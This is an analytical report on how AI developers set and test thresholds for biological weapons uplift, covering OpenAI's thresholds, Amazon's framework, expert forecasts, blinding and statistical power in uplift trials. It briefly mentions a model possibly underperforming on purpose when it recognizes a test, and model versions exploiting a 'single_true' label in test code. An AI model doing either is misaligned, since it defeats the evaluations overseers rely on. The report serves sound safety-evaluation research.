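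OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI also sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for the tests it uses as evidence. Four of these are for High, all on benchmarks of laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge.

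| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers. On the third test, the model scores above the threshold only if refusals are counted this way. With three of the four scores above the threshold, OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily," adding that wet-lab uplift studies might change the conclusion.

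These numbers are clearer than Anthropic's verbal definitions. Three of the four thresholds are roughly the score that the best fifth of experts would reach, and the fourth is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together. But the High level is defined by what novices can do with help, and the benchmarks don't measure that because they have no human users and no control arm.

OpenAI assesses the Critical level with four tests of a model's ability to predict or design biological experiments, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult for three of the four, and that internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts informed its choices.

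In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's November finding that its newest models are also High in biology. He doubts that they are Critical but is not confident that they aren't, partly because a model might deliberately underperform when it recognizes a test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that it has no indicative threshold yet for "concerning uplift" in the simulated laboratory exercise in its report. Without a threshold, the exercise is exploratory, because readers could call any score alarming or mild.

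Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also measures uplift relative to a baseline, according to the mapping of company policies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. DeepMind's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes the attacker partly by resources ("medium resourced"), whereas Anthropic and OpenAI refer to training. It does not specify how reliably an attacker must succeed. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's just because the companies assume different attackers.

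### A threshold written as a formula

Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* in July 2026 to make such judgments comparable. They tried the framework on an unreleased model with 527 participants, 139 of whom worked on a biological scenario. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. They planned an attack by a lone person with $7,500, and experts scored the plans.

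The framework finds material uplift if, on any one measure, the plans pass both of these tests:

- Statistical: P is below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction.
- Practical: (average score with AI − average score without AI) ≥ 0.10 × (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

The practical test requires a gain of one point on measures scored from 0 to 10, and a gain of 10 percentage points on estimated probabilities of success.

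The plans must also pass in two comparisons. The first is between people who used AI from the start and people who had only the internet. The second is within a group of people who spent a day planning without AI, then came back and revised their plans with it. The researchers compared their scores before and after the revision.

Only the radiological scenario met the standard for material uplift, and biology raised the least concern. Amazon then retrained the model on the problems the study had found, updated its content filters, and tested again. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Unlike many evaluations, the framework therefore includes acting on the results, and the researchers say they fixed the criteria in advance.

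The formula nevertheless makes it fairly hard to find danger. Its statistical test checks whether uplift is above zero, while its practical test compares only the best estimate with the threshold. Suppose the estimated gain is 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.1. Under the framework, this counts as no material uplift, although the data are also consistent with a gain of twice the threshold. A result that doesn't meet the formula's criteria is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

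Requiring uplift in both comparisons reduces false alarms, but an attacker needs only one kind of uplift. A chatbot could help someone who uses it from the first day even if it couldn't improve a plan they had already made. The researchers found that a chatbot can even improve results in one comparison and worsen them in the other.

The revision comparison, by contrast, probably overstates what AI contributed. Participants got four extra hours along with the AI, and the control group did not return for a second day, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time.

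A supplementary criterion bases its thresholds on past plots. Of 89 biological plots in a database, 23 led to use of an agent, so AI-assisted plans meet the threshold if they have at least a 26% chance of getting that far. Technical experts put the chance at 7% and operational experts at 25%, and the framework uses the lower figure. For radiological weapons, three of 42 plots led to use, so the threshold is 7%. The 7% estimate for biology, though far below the biological threshold, would have met the radiological one. Under this method, the more often past attackers succeeded with a type of weapon, the more capable an AI-assisted novice must be before the model is considered dangerous.

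### From uplift to expected deaths

Policymakers cannot tell how much harm to expect from a fivefold uplift or a tenth of a scoring scale without an estimate linking these measures to harm. The main attempt so far is a survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people.

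The median expert put the annual probability of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, is at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Taken at face value, a figure like this could justify a threshold and help a government decide how much to spend on safeguards.

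The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Most participants thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

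The experts were badly wrong about timing, but that does not show whether they were right about the risk. They may have imagined a 2030s model that would be better at everything else too, in which case o3's score indicates less risk than they supposed. Their answers also seem inconsistent. When the question assumed that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, lower than the 1.5% they gave for the test score, although physical success by non-experts ought to be more worrying than correct answers on a test. The 1.5% is best read as a rough sign that experts would take such a score seriously.

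The survey is more useful for deciding what to do after a model crosses a threshold. In the influenza scenario, the median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI companies can take only the first of these measures, so a threshold that triggers action only by the developer leaves out mandatory screening.

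### Who should choose the number

The company that built a model usually sets the danger threshold, chooses the test and judges the result, so it can favor the answer it wants at each step. Consulting outside experts improves the threshold, as it did when OpenAI surveyed 14 of them, but the company still decides what to do with their advice.

Scientists can estimate how many more people would succeed at a task, and perhaps how much that adds to the chance of an epidemic. How much added risk to accept and which of the two rules to apply to uncertain results are questions of values. A government has a better claim to answer them than a company that profits from the release. Governments could at least settle which harm everyone is trying to prevent. California's law refers to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, Amazon's framework to at least 100 casualties, and the forecasting survey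 to 100,000 deaths.

The argument against official thresholds is that laws change more slowly than models. To address this, a regulator could set the acceptable risk and the required certainty in rules and let technical bodies update the tests. Independent testers can already influence a release without a legal threshold. SecureBio got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and found that one variant, tested without its outer layer of safeguards, rarely refused a dangerous type of request. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request in the test. But a company that disagreed with its testers could have ignored them.

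### Learning or moving the goalposts

A threshold sometimes has to change because a scoring rubric turns out to be flawed or a test stops distinguishing between models. The Amazon researchers expect to recalibrate their own numbers as models improve. A change is suspicious when it comes right after an unwelcome result and reverses the conclusion.

One way to tell is to ask whether the reason for the change would have been just as good if the result had gone the other way. OpenAI retired two tests for its Critical threshold in September 2026. In one, the model had to find the single protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. OpenAI discovered that some development versions could tell from a label in the test's software, "single_true," that only one protein was correct, which is a defect whatever the score. OpenAI also says that it had begun work on replacements before testing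 Astra, and it published Astra's results on the old tests one last time. Astra was below the threshold on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not change the conclusion.

The possible retirements at the High level deserve more suspicion. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four tests because models may have reached the highest scores the tests can usefully measure. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four, including both of these. Dropping them would change the count from three out of four to one out of two, with no change in what the model can do. A test that models have maxed out can no longer rank new models, but those models still passed the threshold, so OpenAI could retire the tests and keep the finding.

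Publishing a list of changes makes this kind of checking easier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report, including a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer could go further by applying the old and new thresholds to the same model and keeping the stricter safeguards until the next test.

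The forecasting survey is a harder case. After o3 matched the virologists, an expert who had associated that score with a fivefold rise in risk could either accept the higher estimate or decide that the test mattered less than expected. Discounting the test only because the models passed would be changing the threshold to avoid the result. The Active Site trial later gave an independent reason to discount it, since beginners using o3 and similar models mostly failed at lab work. An expert who lowers the estimate for that reason should also be ready to raise it if beginners succeed in a later trial.

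## Blinding graders, analysts and participants

Graders assign the scores that are compared with the threshold for danger. If they know which plans came from people with AI, their beliefs about AI can affect the scores without their noticing. Blinding keeps people in a study from knowing which arm a participant or sample belongs to. The label "double blind" doesn't specify who is blinded, and Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) call it ambiguous in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. It is clearer to discuss each role separately.

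| Who knows the arm | What can go wrong | Can an uplift study prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | They try harder, give up or quit because of what they expect from AI | Rarely, because they can see whether they have a chatbot |
| Laboratory staff | They give one arm more help or encouragement | Partly, by forbidding help and limiting contact |
| Graders | They score the same work higher or lower | Yes, although writing style may reveal the arm |
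| Data analysts | They choose exclusions and tests that favor the answer they expect | Yes, until the analysis is final |

Medical researchers use "performance bias" to mean distortions from differences in how people behave or receive care. They use "detection bias" or "ascertainment bias" to mean distortions in how graders measure the outcome.

### How much unblinded graders distort results

The most direct evidence comes from medical trials in which one assessor knew each patient's treatment, another did not, and both judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The odds ratio from the unblinded assessors divided by the odds ratio from the blinded ones averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated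 its odds ratio by 36% on average.

Suppose AI has no effect in an uplift study, and a blinded grader would pass 20 of 100 plans in each arm. A bias of the same size would raise the odds ratio for success from 1 to about 1.56. That is only eight extra passes in the AI arm, or 4% of all plans. The risk ratio would then be 1.4, about the same as the uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task.

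In the medical trials, a small share of assessments was enough to bias the results. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

Later research makes the size of the bias less certain. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three reviews of trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 14% on average. Moustgaard's team, which included Hróbjartsson, compared separate trials of similar treatments, some with blinded assessors and some without. Across 46 sets of trials with subjective outcomes, the team found no average difference (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18).

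Separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding, so comparing blinded and unblinded judgments of the same patients is the better test. But most of the 21 trials in the 2012 review studied surgery or other procedures and had subjective outcomes, so their results may not apply widely. Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed its effect, but they still recommended blinding. Unblinded grading is probably a real but variable problem, and more of a worry when experts score an attack plan for "viability" than when someone counts living cells.

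The direction of the bias is also harder to predict in biorisk research than in medicine, where assessors usually hope that the new treatment works. A worried grader may find a fluent AI-assisted plan especially dangerous, while a skeptical one may search it for invented facts. If the graders knew which plans were AI-assisted, readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

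### Active Site's procedure

Blinding took considerable organization in the Active Site trial:

1. An independent statistician assigned participants using public random numbers, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. Because the team had registered the draw times, outsiders could detect whether anyone had redrawn an assignment.
2. The statistician loaded the assignments directly into the study database, which hid them from staff.
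3. Each participant received a secret code for labeling samples and a separate pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf," for daily use. A staff member who knew Wise Wolf could not pick out that person's samples.
4. Two coordinators who knew the arms collected the samples. They had no part in designing the study, testing the samples or analyzing the data.
5. The team mixed samples from both arms into batches before testing, so that the time of delivery would not give the arm away.
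6. The analysts wrote their plan and their code before they learned who had used AI.

The couriers were important because the arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who collected a sample from a participant would have known which arm the participant was in.

Instruments produced most of the results, so a tester's expectations could have little effect on them. An automated counter measured the cells, and a sequencing company read the DNA. Blinding was more useful for decisions that people had to make, such as lowering the standard for virus production after the last session.

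Another such decision was who counted as a regular attender. An independent committee of three made it from attendance logs and completion times, without knowing which arm each participant was in. The decision mattered because the difference in cell culture success was statistically significant only among regular attenders. At least one committee member was from SecureBio, which is on the worried side of the debate, but a blinded member has no way to favor one arm. Blinding can let people with strong views contribute to a study without trusting one another completely.

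Later work on the trial lacked this blinding. The SecureBio and RAND researchers who re-counted the workable cloning plans read participants' conversations with chatbots, so they knew that those participants had used AI.

### Grading written plans

Written plans need blinded grading more than laboratory samples do, because experts have to judge whether a plan would work. They are also harder to blind, because graders may be able to infer from the prose who had help. OpenAI blinded its graders, for example, but the length and detail of the answers may have revealed which study arm they came from.

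In RAND's study, the experts' group discussion lowered the average score by more than twice the difference between plans made with and without AI. Discussion may reduce bias by making graders defend their scores. In the one trial in Hróbjartsson's review where unblinded assessors reached a consensus, their judgments showed no bias, though a single trial can't establish that consensus was the reason. Discussion can also spread bias, for example if one expert remarks that a plan sounds like ChatGPT.

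Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is harder to assess. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer whose published results omit key methodological details because of safety concerns. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for AI safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that the trial's value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinize its methods.

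Their standard requires a company that uses human graders to state whether the graders were blinded and whether they agreed with one another. For full credit, the company also has to give the number of graders per answer, a measure of their agreement and the method for settling disagreements. The standard covers only benchmarks, but its grading rules would also suit uplift studies. A company could report all of this in a short paragraph without helping an attacker.

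### Dealing with telltale prose

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing metadata, presenting answers in random order, and using graders who have no other role in the study. These steps take little effort and remove clues such as file names and dates, but they do not change the wording of the answers.

Researchers could have someone rewrite every answer in a common style. An editor without biological training might introduce errors, while one with training might correct the answers without noticing. A language model would be faster, but it might refuse to handle an attack plan, or it might fill gaps in the weaker answers and make the study arms look more alike. Having participants enter their plans in a form with fixed headings and word limits is safer. However, some of the extra detail in AI-assisted answers may reflect real help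 from the AI, and a word limit could hide it.

Researchers can also measure how well the blinding worked by asking graders to guess each plan's arm after scoring it. If there are 100 plans, half from each arm, a grader with no clues will guess about 50 correctly on average and has about a 3% chance of guessing 60 or more. But if AI improves plans, a grader can also beat chance by guessing that the good ones came from the AI arm. Researchers should therefore check whether graders beat chance among plans with the same score. If they do, something other than quality is probably revealing the arm.

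A separate experiment could measure how much graders' beliefs about AI bias their scores. Two groups of graders would score the same plans, with "AI" or "no AI" labels assigned at random. Any consistent difference in scores between plans labeled "AI" and the same plans labeled "no AI" would come from the graders' beliefs. Some labels would be false, so the researchers would have to explain the deception to the graders afterward.

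Double grading, in which two or more experts score each plan independently, reduces the influence of any one person. Raw agreement can be misleading, however. If two graders each pass 20% of plans at random, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of plans, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. The guidelines suggest setting a minimum for the chosen agreement statistic, and give 0.70 as an example for a related statistic. They also recommend training graders together and checking whether their standards change over time. But agreement shows only that graders are consistent. Two experts can agree closely because both recognize a chatbot's style and give it higher scores.

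Machine grading would make it cheap to score every plan several times. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes a program that graded biology answers from 11 language models and, in preliminary tests, matched human experts. The models wrote those answers without human help, so the program might grade plans by novices less well.

McCaslin and colleagues note that automated graders can recognize text from their own family of models and score it more favorably. In an uplift study, only the AI arm is likely to contain much of this text, so the bias would look like uplift. Researchers can use a grader from a different family and compare its scores with those of human experts. They need to make this comparison separately for each arm, because a grader can match the experts well overall and still score one arm slightly too high.

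### Participants who know what they have

Nobody has a chatbot equivalent of the identical-looking placebo pill used in drug trials, because participants have to talk to a chatbot to use it. The guidelines suggest giving the control arm the same screen layout with the AI features turned off, which removes differences in the interface, but participants can still tell whether they have the AI. Researchers could give the control arm a much weaker chatbot, but the study would then measure the advantage of one model over another rather than that of AI over the internet.

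Participants' expectations can affect how they work. People with AI may persist because they believe it will solve their problem, or try less hard because they think it already has. People without AI may feel cheated and lose interest, or set out to prove that they don't need it. In medicine, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, control patients quit more often than treated patients when they know which group they are in. Patients who know their treatment also exaggerate its benefits by about half a standard deviation when they report their own results.

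The Active Site trial could have disappointed participants in the internet-only arm. Everyone took the four-hour course on language models before random assignment, so these participants had just learned to use a tool that they then could not use in the trial. The bonus for staying until the end discouraged quitting but not halfhearted work, because it did not depend on success.

There is little sign that this happened. Almost equal numbers of participants in the two arms fell short of the attendance standard, and participants in both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout the study. These self-reports are reassuring but not conclusive, because people may not notice or admit that they have stopped trying. The guidelines recommend also recording how long participants actively work and how often they revise. Such records can show a difference in effort, but not whether expectations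 caused it.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the effect of participants' expectations as an error. Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between minimizing it as a distortion and accepting it as part of how people use AI in the real world. Researchers have reason to remove the effect if they want to measure what a model can do, or to compare two studies that described AI differently to their participants. There is reason to keep it when studying what happens once the public gets access to a model, because a would-be attacker may also attempt more after getting a chatbot. If confidence alone led more people to start a difficult task, it would still add to the risk.

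The second view is more convincing for the AI arm than for the control arm. If participants in the control arm perform worse because they are disappointed not to get AI, the study overstates uplift, since attackers outside the experiment have not just been denied AI by random assignment. Paying both arms for success would reduce this problem without blinding participants.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers settle how they will calculate a result before they can see it. Physicists use this method partly because teams that can see their result tend to look for mistakes only when it is surprising. Biorisk researchers could easily have the same bias.

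The simplest way to blind analysts is to rename the arms X and Y. However, an analyst who hopes for a null result can still choose the exclusions and tests that bring X and Y closer together, without knowing which arm had AI. Renaming does more to deter an analyst who hopes for an alarming result, because a choice that widens the gap may turn out to favor the internet-only arm. To guard against both biases, a team can remove the arm labels or shuffle them at random among participants. Shuffling lets analysts test their code on realistic data, while any difference they see between the arms is due to chance.

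Analysts can sometimes infer a participant's arm from data that don't label it. A file that lists how many prompts each participant sent to a chatbot will show zeros or blanks for nearly everyone in the control arm, so analysts should not receive it until they have fixed the main analysis. Hong and colleagues specified their subgroup analyses before unblinding, except those based on how much participants used language models and YouTube.

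The Active Site team's changes to its main test and virus standard counted as blind analysis in this sense, but its later pooled model did not.

### The rubric comes first

Blinded graders can still produce a biased result if the rubric favors one arm. For example, if a rubric awards a point for every relevant detail, a participant with a chatbot can paste in a long list, and an impartial grader will have to award the points even if the plan would fail at the first step. The guidelines call for applying the same criteria to both arms and registering them in advance, but a rubric that meets both requirements can still measure the wrong thing.

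Scenarios and tasks can also be biased in ways that blinding graders does not correct. Hiding the study arms from graders would not have helped the RAND team that disputed its scenario. If the obstacles in a laboratory trial were chosen to hinder people without AI, the result would favor AI even if a machine scored every sample perfectly.

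## Sample size and statistical power

Blinding and pre-registration help prevent people from biasing a result, but they don't reduce the effect of chance. In a trial with too few participants, chance can hide a real effect or make a small one look large. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling of the success rate will miss a real doubling one time in five.

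*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which reviews experiments on harmful uplift, lists inadequate sample sizes among the weaknesses of existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, but only three had more than 1,000.

### How many people a trial needs

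When the outcome is success or failure, researchers can estimate the number of participants they need with this formula:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of participants in each arm.
- p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers expect without and with AI.
- p₂ − p₁ is the difference they want to be able to detect. Because the formula squares it, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.
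- p(1 − p) measures how much a success-or-failure outcome varies by chance. It is largest when half the participants succeed.
- z_α depends on the false alarm rate the researchers accept. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%.
- z_β depends on power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it on the three core tasks together, using a one-sided 5% test with 90% power. The first term is then (1.645 + 1.28)², or about 8.6, the bracket is 0.39, and the squared difference is 0.047, which gives about 72 people per arm. A common variant of the formula, which averages the two success rates when allowing for false alarms, gives 75, matching the team's figure. The team aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

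### Where Active Site's estimate went wrong

The expected rates came from simulations based on pilot work. The team estimated a success rate for each task and combined them, assuming that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production.

| Task | Expected without AI | Actual | Expected with AI | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
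| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The power calculation predicted almost exactly how often beginners without AI would succeed at cell culture, although Hong and colleagues write that they did much better than anticipated. The shortfall in successes came from cloning and virus production, where the team expected more than three times as many successes without AI as it got. Under the plan, about 45 of the 153 participants would have completed all three tasks. Nine did, so a comparison of success rates has only nine successes to draw on, regardless of the number of participants.

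The outside forecasters were also too optimistic, but less so. Planning around their predictions of 12% and 27% would have required about 115 people per arm. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

| Success rate without AI and with it | Power | Participants per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (Active Site's plan) | 90% | About 75 |
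| 12% and 27% (forecasts) | 90% | About 115 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% (a doubling of the observed rate) | 80% | About 250 |
| 6.6% and 33% (a fivefold rise) | 90% | About 35 |
| 55% and 69% (the cell culture result) | 80% | About 155 |

The trial was therefore more than large enough to detect a fivefold rise and far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

These figures are rough. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 14.5%. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 630 people per arm at the low end and about 100 at the high end. The formula also assumes a z-test, but the team later adopted Fisher's exact test, which needs roughly 12% more people, or about 84 per arm under the original plan.

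After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its statistical power using the success rate in the internet-only arm. They estimated 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (12.3% of people succeeding with AI) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (17.4%). Because they used the observed success rate only for the control arm and chose the effect sizes separately, their calculation avoids a common objection to calculating power after a study, which is that using the observed effect adds no information beyond the P value.

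At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 250 people per arm would cost about $6.2 million. The real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed, according to METR's post. Instead of recruiting more people, researchers could choose a task that more people complete, or allow more time. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, as well as larger pilots to estimate success rates before the main study. However, an easier task may be a worse stand-in for the dangerous one, and a longer trial gives AI companies more time to replace the models being tested.

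A team following *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would usually need a larger trial than Active Site's. When no earlier results are available, the paper suggests planning to detect a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). With the paper's significance cutoff of 0.005, a two-sided test and 80% power, this requires about 170 to 300 people per arm.

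### Why small studies exaggerate

The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each arm. Suppose four had succeeded with AI and one without, a better result for AI than the pilot produced. If AI had no effect, at least four of the five successes would fall in the AI arm by chance 26 times in 252. The one-sided P value would therefore be about 0.10, so even success rates of 80% and 20% would not differ significantly.

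With five people per arm, only three results would show a significant benefit from AI: five successes with AI against none without it, five against one, and four against none. The gap in each is at least 80 percentage points. If AI really raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, the study would have a 14% chance of finding a significant benefit, and any significant estimate would be at least twice the true effect of 40 points.

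A small study can reach significance only when luck adds to the real effect, so people who pay attention only to significant results see inflated estimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Having more participants reduces the problem, but a trial of Active Site's size still has it. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, a significant result would therefore have overstated the effect.

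The guidelines for AI trials cite evidence that when other teams repeat studies in the social and behavioral sciences, the effects are typically less than half the size of the original estimates. Likely reasons include the winner's curse, selective publication and flexible analysis.

Small studies can support either side's prior belief. A significant result from one overstates the danger, while a null result doesn't rule out a danger that the study had little chance of detecting. A trend that falls short of significance can be read either way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* summarizes the Los Alamos result as a trend favoring AI in an underpowered study. That summary is accurate, but a worried reader can cite the trend as evidence of danger, and a skeptic can dismiss it because the study was underpowered.

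McCaslin and colleagues accept that cost may force researchers to run small studies, and ask them to state what their study does and does not have the power to show. Researchers could easily do this before recruiting anyone, by publishing the smallest effect they expect to detect. A study with 55 people per arm, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' sample, has 80% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to about 23%. Readers who knew this would not take a null result as evidence against a doubling.

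### What Active Site's null result rules out

According to Hong and colleagues' figures, a trial like theirs would return a null result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. After a null result, a reader who started out undecided between a doubling and no effect should still give the doubling a 40% chance. The trial is stronger evidence against a tripling of the odds. A reader who started out undecided between a tripling and no effect should now give the tripling about a 22% chance.

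The confidence interval is more informative than the power calculation because it uses the trial's result. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes the 21.6-point rise that the team designed the trial to detect. A doubling of the observed rate would be a rise of 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval. "Underpowered" is therefore a fair description if the concern is a doubling, but the trial still provides evidence against larger rises.

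An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, and test whether the data can rule out an effect that large. They start by assuming that uplift is at least as large as the margin and need evidence of safety to reject that assumption, whereas in an ordinary test they assume that AI has no effect and look for evidence of danger. A full equivalence test also checks whether the data can rule out large effects in the other direction, but a developer worried about misuse needs only the upper limit.

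The procedure can require many participants. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI and the margin is a rise of 6.6 percentage points. If AI has no effect, a trial needs about 175 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out the margin. If AI raises the success rate by a relative 30%, close to the best estimate from Active Site's pooled model, the trial needs about 400 per arm, because the true effect is closer to the margin.

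The result can also depend on how researchers express the margin. A one-sided equivalence test at 5% compares the margin with the upper limit of a 90% interval. For Active Site's primary outcome, that limit is a rise of about 5.4 points, so the trial would have ruled out a rise of 6.6 points. As a ratio, the limit is about 2.2, so the trial would not have ruled out a doubling. The results differ because a margin of 6.6 points treats the success rate without AI as known, while the ratio allows for uncertainty about it. Hong and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, so anyone who applied one now could choose the version that gave the result they preferred.

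A team that doesn't want to defend a margin can report an upper confidence bound and let readers compare it with their own thresholds. The bound is also useful when nobody succeeds. If none of 100 participants with AI completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Without an agreed threshold, though, readers can still disagree about what the bound means.

### Getting more from the same participants

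Counting partial progress uses data from all participants, including those who never finish. Active Site explains in its summary that the trial was better at detecting differences on single tasks and steps because success rates there were closer to 50%. Besides step counts, the team had registered a milestone for each task, such as keeping cells healthy through one round of growth instead of three.

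| Milestone | With AI | Internet only | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% | 0.10 |
| Molecular cloning | 29% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 0.61 |
| RNA quantification | 18% | 9% | 0.08 |

None of these differences is significant. The AI group had no lead on the virus milestone, although more of its members fully succeeded at that task. The milestones came fairly late in each task, so they did not separate people who had made a good start from people who had done nothing.

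The more detailed step counts can, but the first step in each task was the participant's own report of having started it. A chatbot that makes people more willing to begin would therefore raise the count without making them more competent. Researchers can partly guard against this by deciding beforehand which steps matter most and giving them more weight.

Testing each person several times is another way to reduce noise. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten participants who alternated between conditions had no scientific background and worked through multiple-choice and written problems over two months. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent. But even with thousands of answers, the sample is only ten people, who may use AI unusually well or badly. The design also suits laboratory work poorly, because someone who learns sterile technique with a chatbot's help still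 knows it when they later work without one.

Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold benefit using Bayesian pooling, which requires assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related. They compared versions of their model by scoring how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, with higher scores being better. The version that assumed related effects scored −309.0 and the version that treated each task separately scored −310.8, a very small difference given the uncertainty in the scores. The data therefore gave little reason to prefer the assumption on which the 1.42-fold estimate largely depends.

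A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a statement of what the analysts thought likely before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues used weakly informative priors, which only make extreme estimates less likely. In a small study, a stronger prior can determine the conclusion. Analysts can show how much the prior matters by repeating the analysis with a prior that a skeptic would accept and another that a worried researcher would accept.

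### Adding participants later

In a sequential design, researchers analyze the data at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. They need stricter cutoffs because a team that runs an ordinary two-sided test at 0.05 five times as data come in has about a 14% chance of a false positive. With the stricter cutoffs, a trial that runs to the end needs somewhat more participants than one with a single analysis to have the same power. Trials that stop early for a large effect tend to overestimate it.

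In a related design, blinded analysts check the success rate across all arms combined partway through a trial and recruit more people if it is lower than expected. This would have suited Active Site's problem, but Active Site assigned all 153 participants at once and they all worked during the same eight weeks, so there was no later group to enlarge by the time the low completion rate was clear. Recruiting in waves would solve this, but it would take longer and the models would change between waves.

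METR's post suggests a "continuous" trial, which keeps recruiting as companies release new models, for periods when decision makers need constant evidence. Each wave would need its own control arm. Otherwise, a change in the participants or the laboratory could be mistaken for an improvement in the models.

Researchers can also get a larger sample by pooling trials. Detecting a doubling would take three or four trials of Active Site's size, if they used the same tasks and reported results in the same way. The guidelines for AI trials recommend using consistent measures and sharing data on individual participants so that others can pool the results. If each trial tests newer models than the last, though, the combined figure is an average that includes models people may no longer use. Pooling also doesn't remove a bias that the trials share, such as a task that favors AI, and the narrower interval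 would make the biased result look more certain.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. The average of Zhang and colleagues' large effect and Active Site's null result would not measure uplift in either planning or laboratory work.

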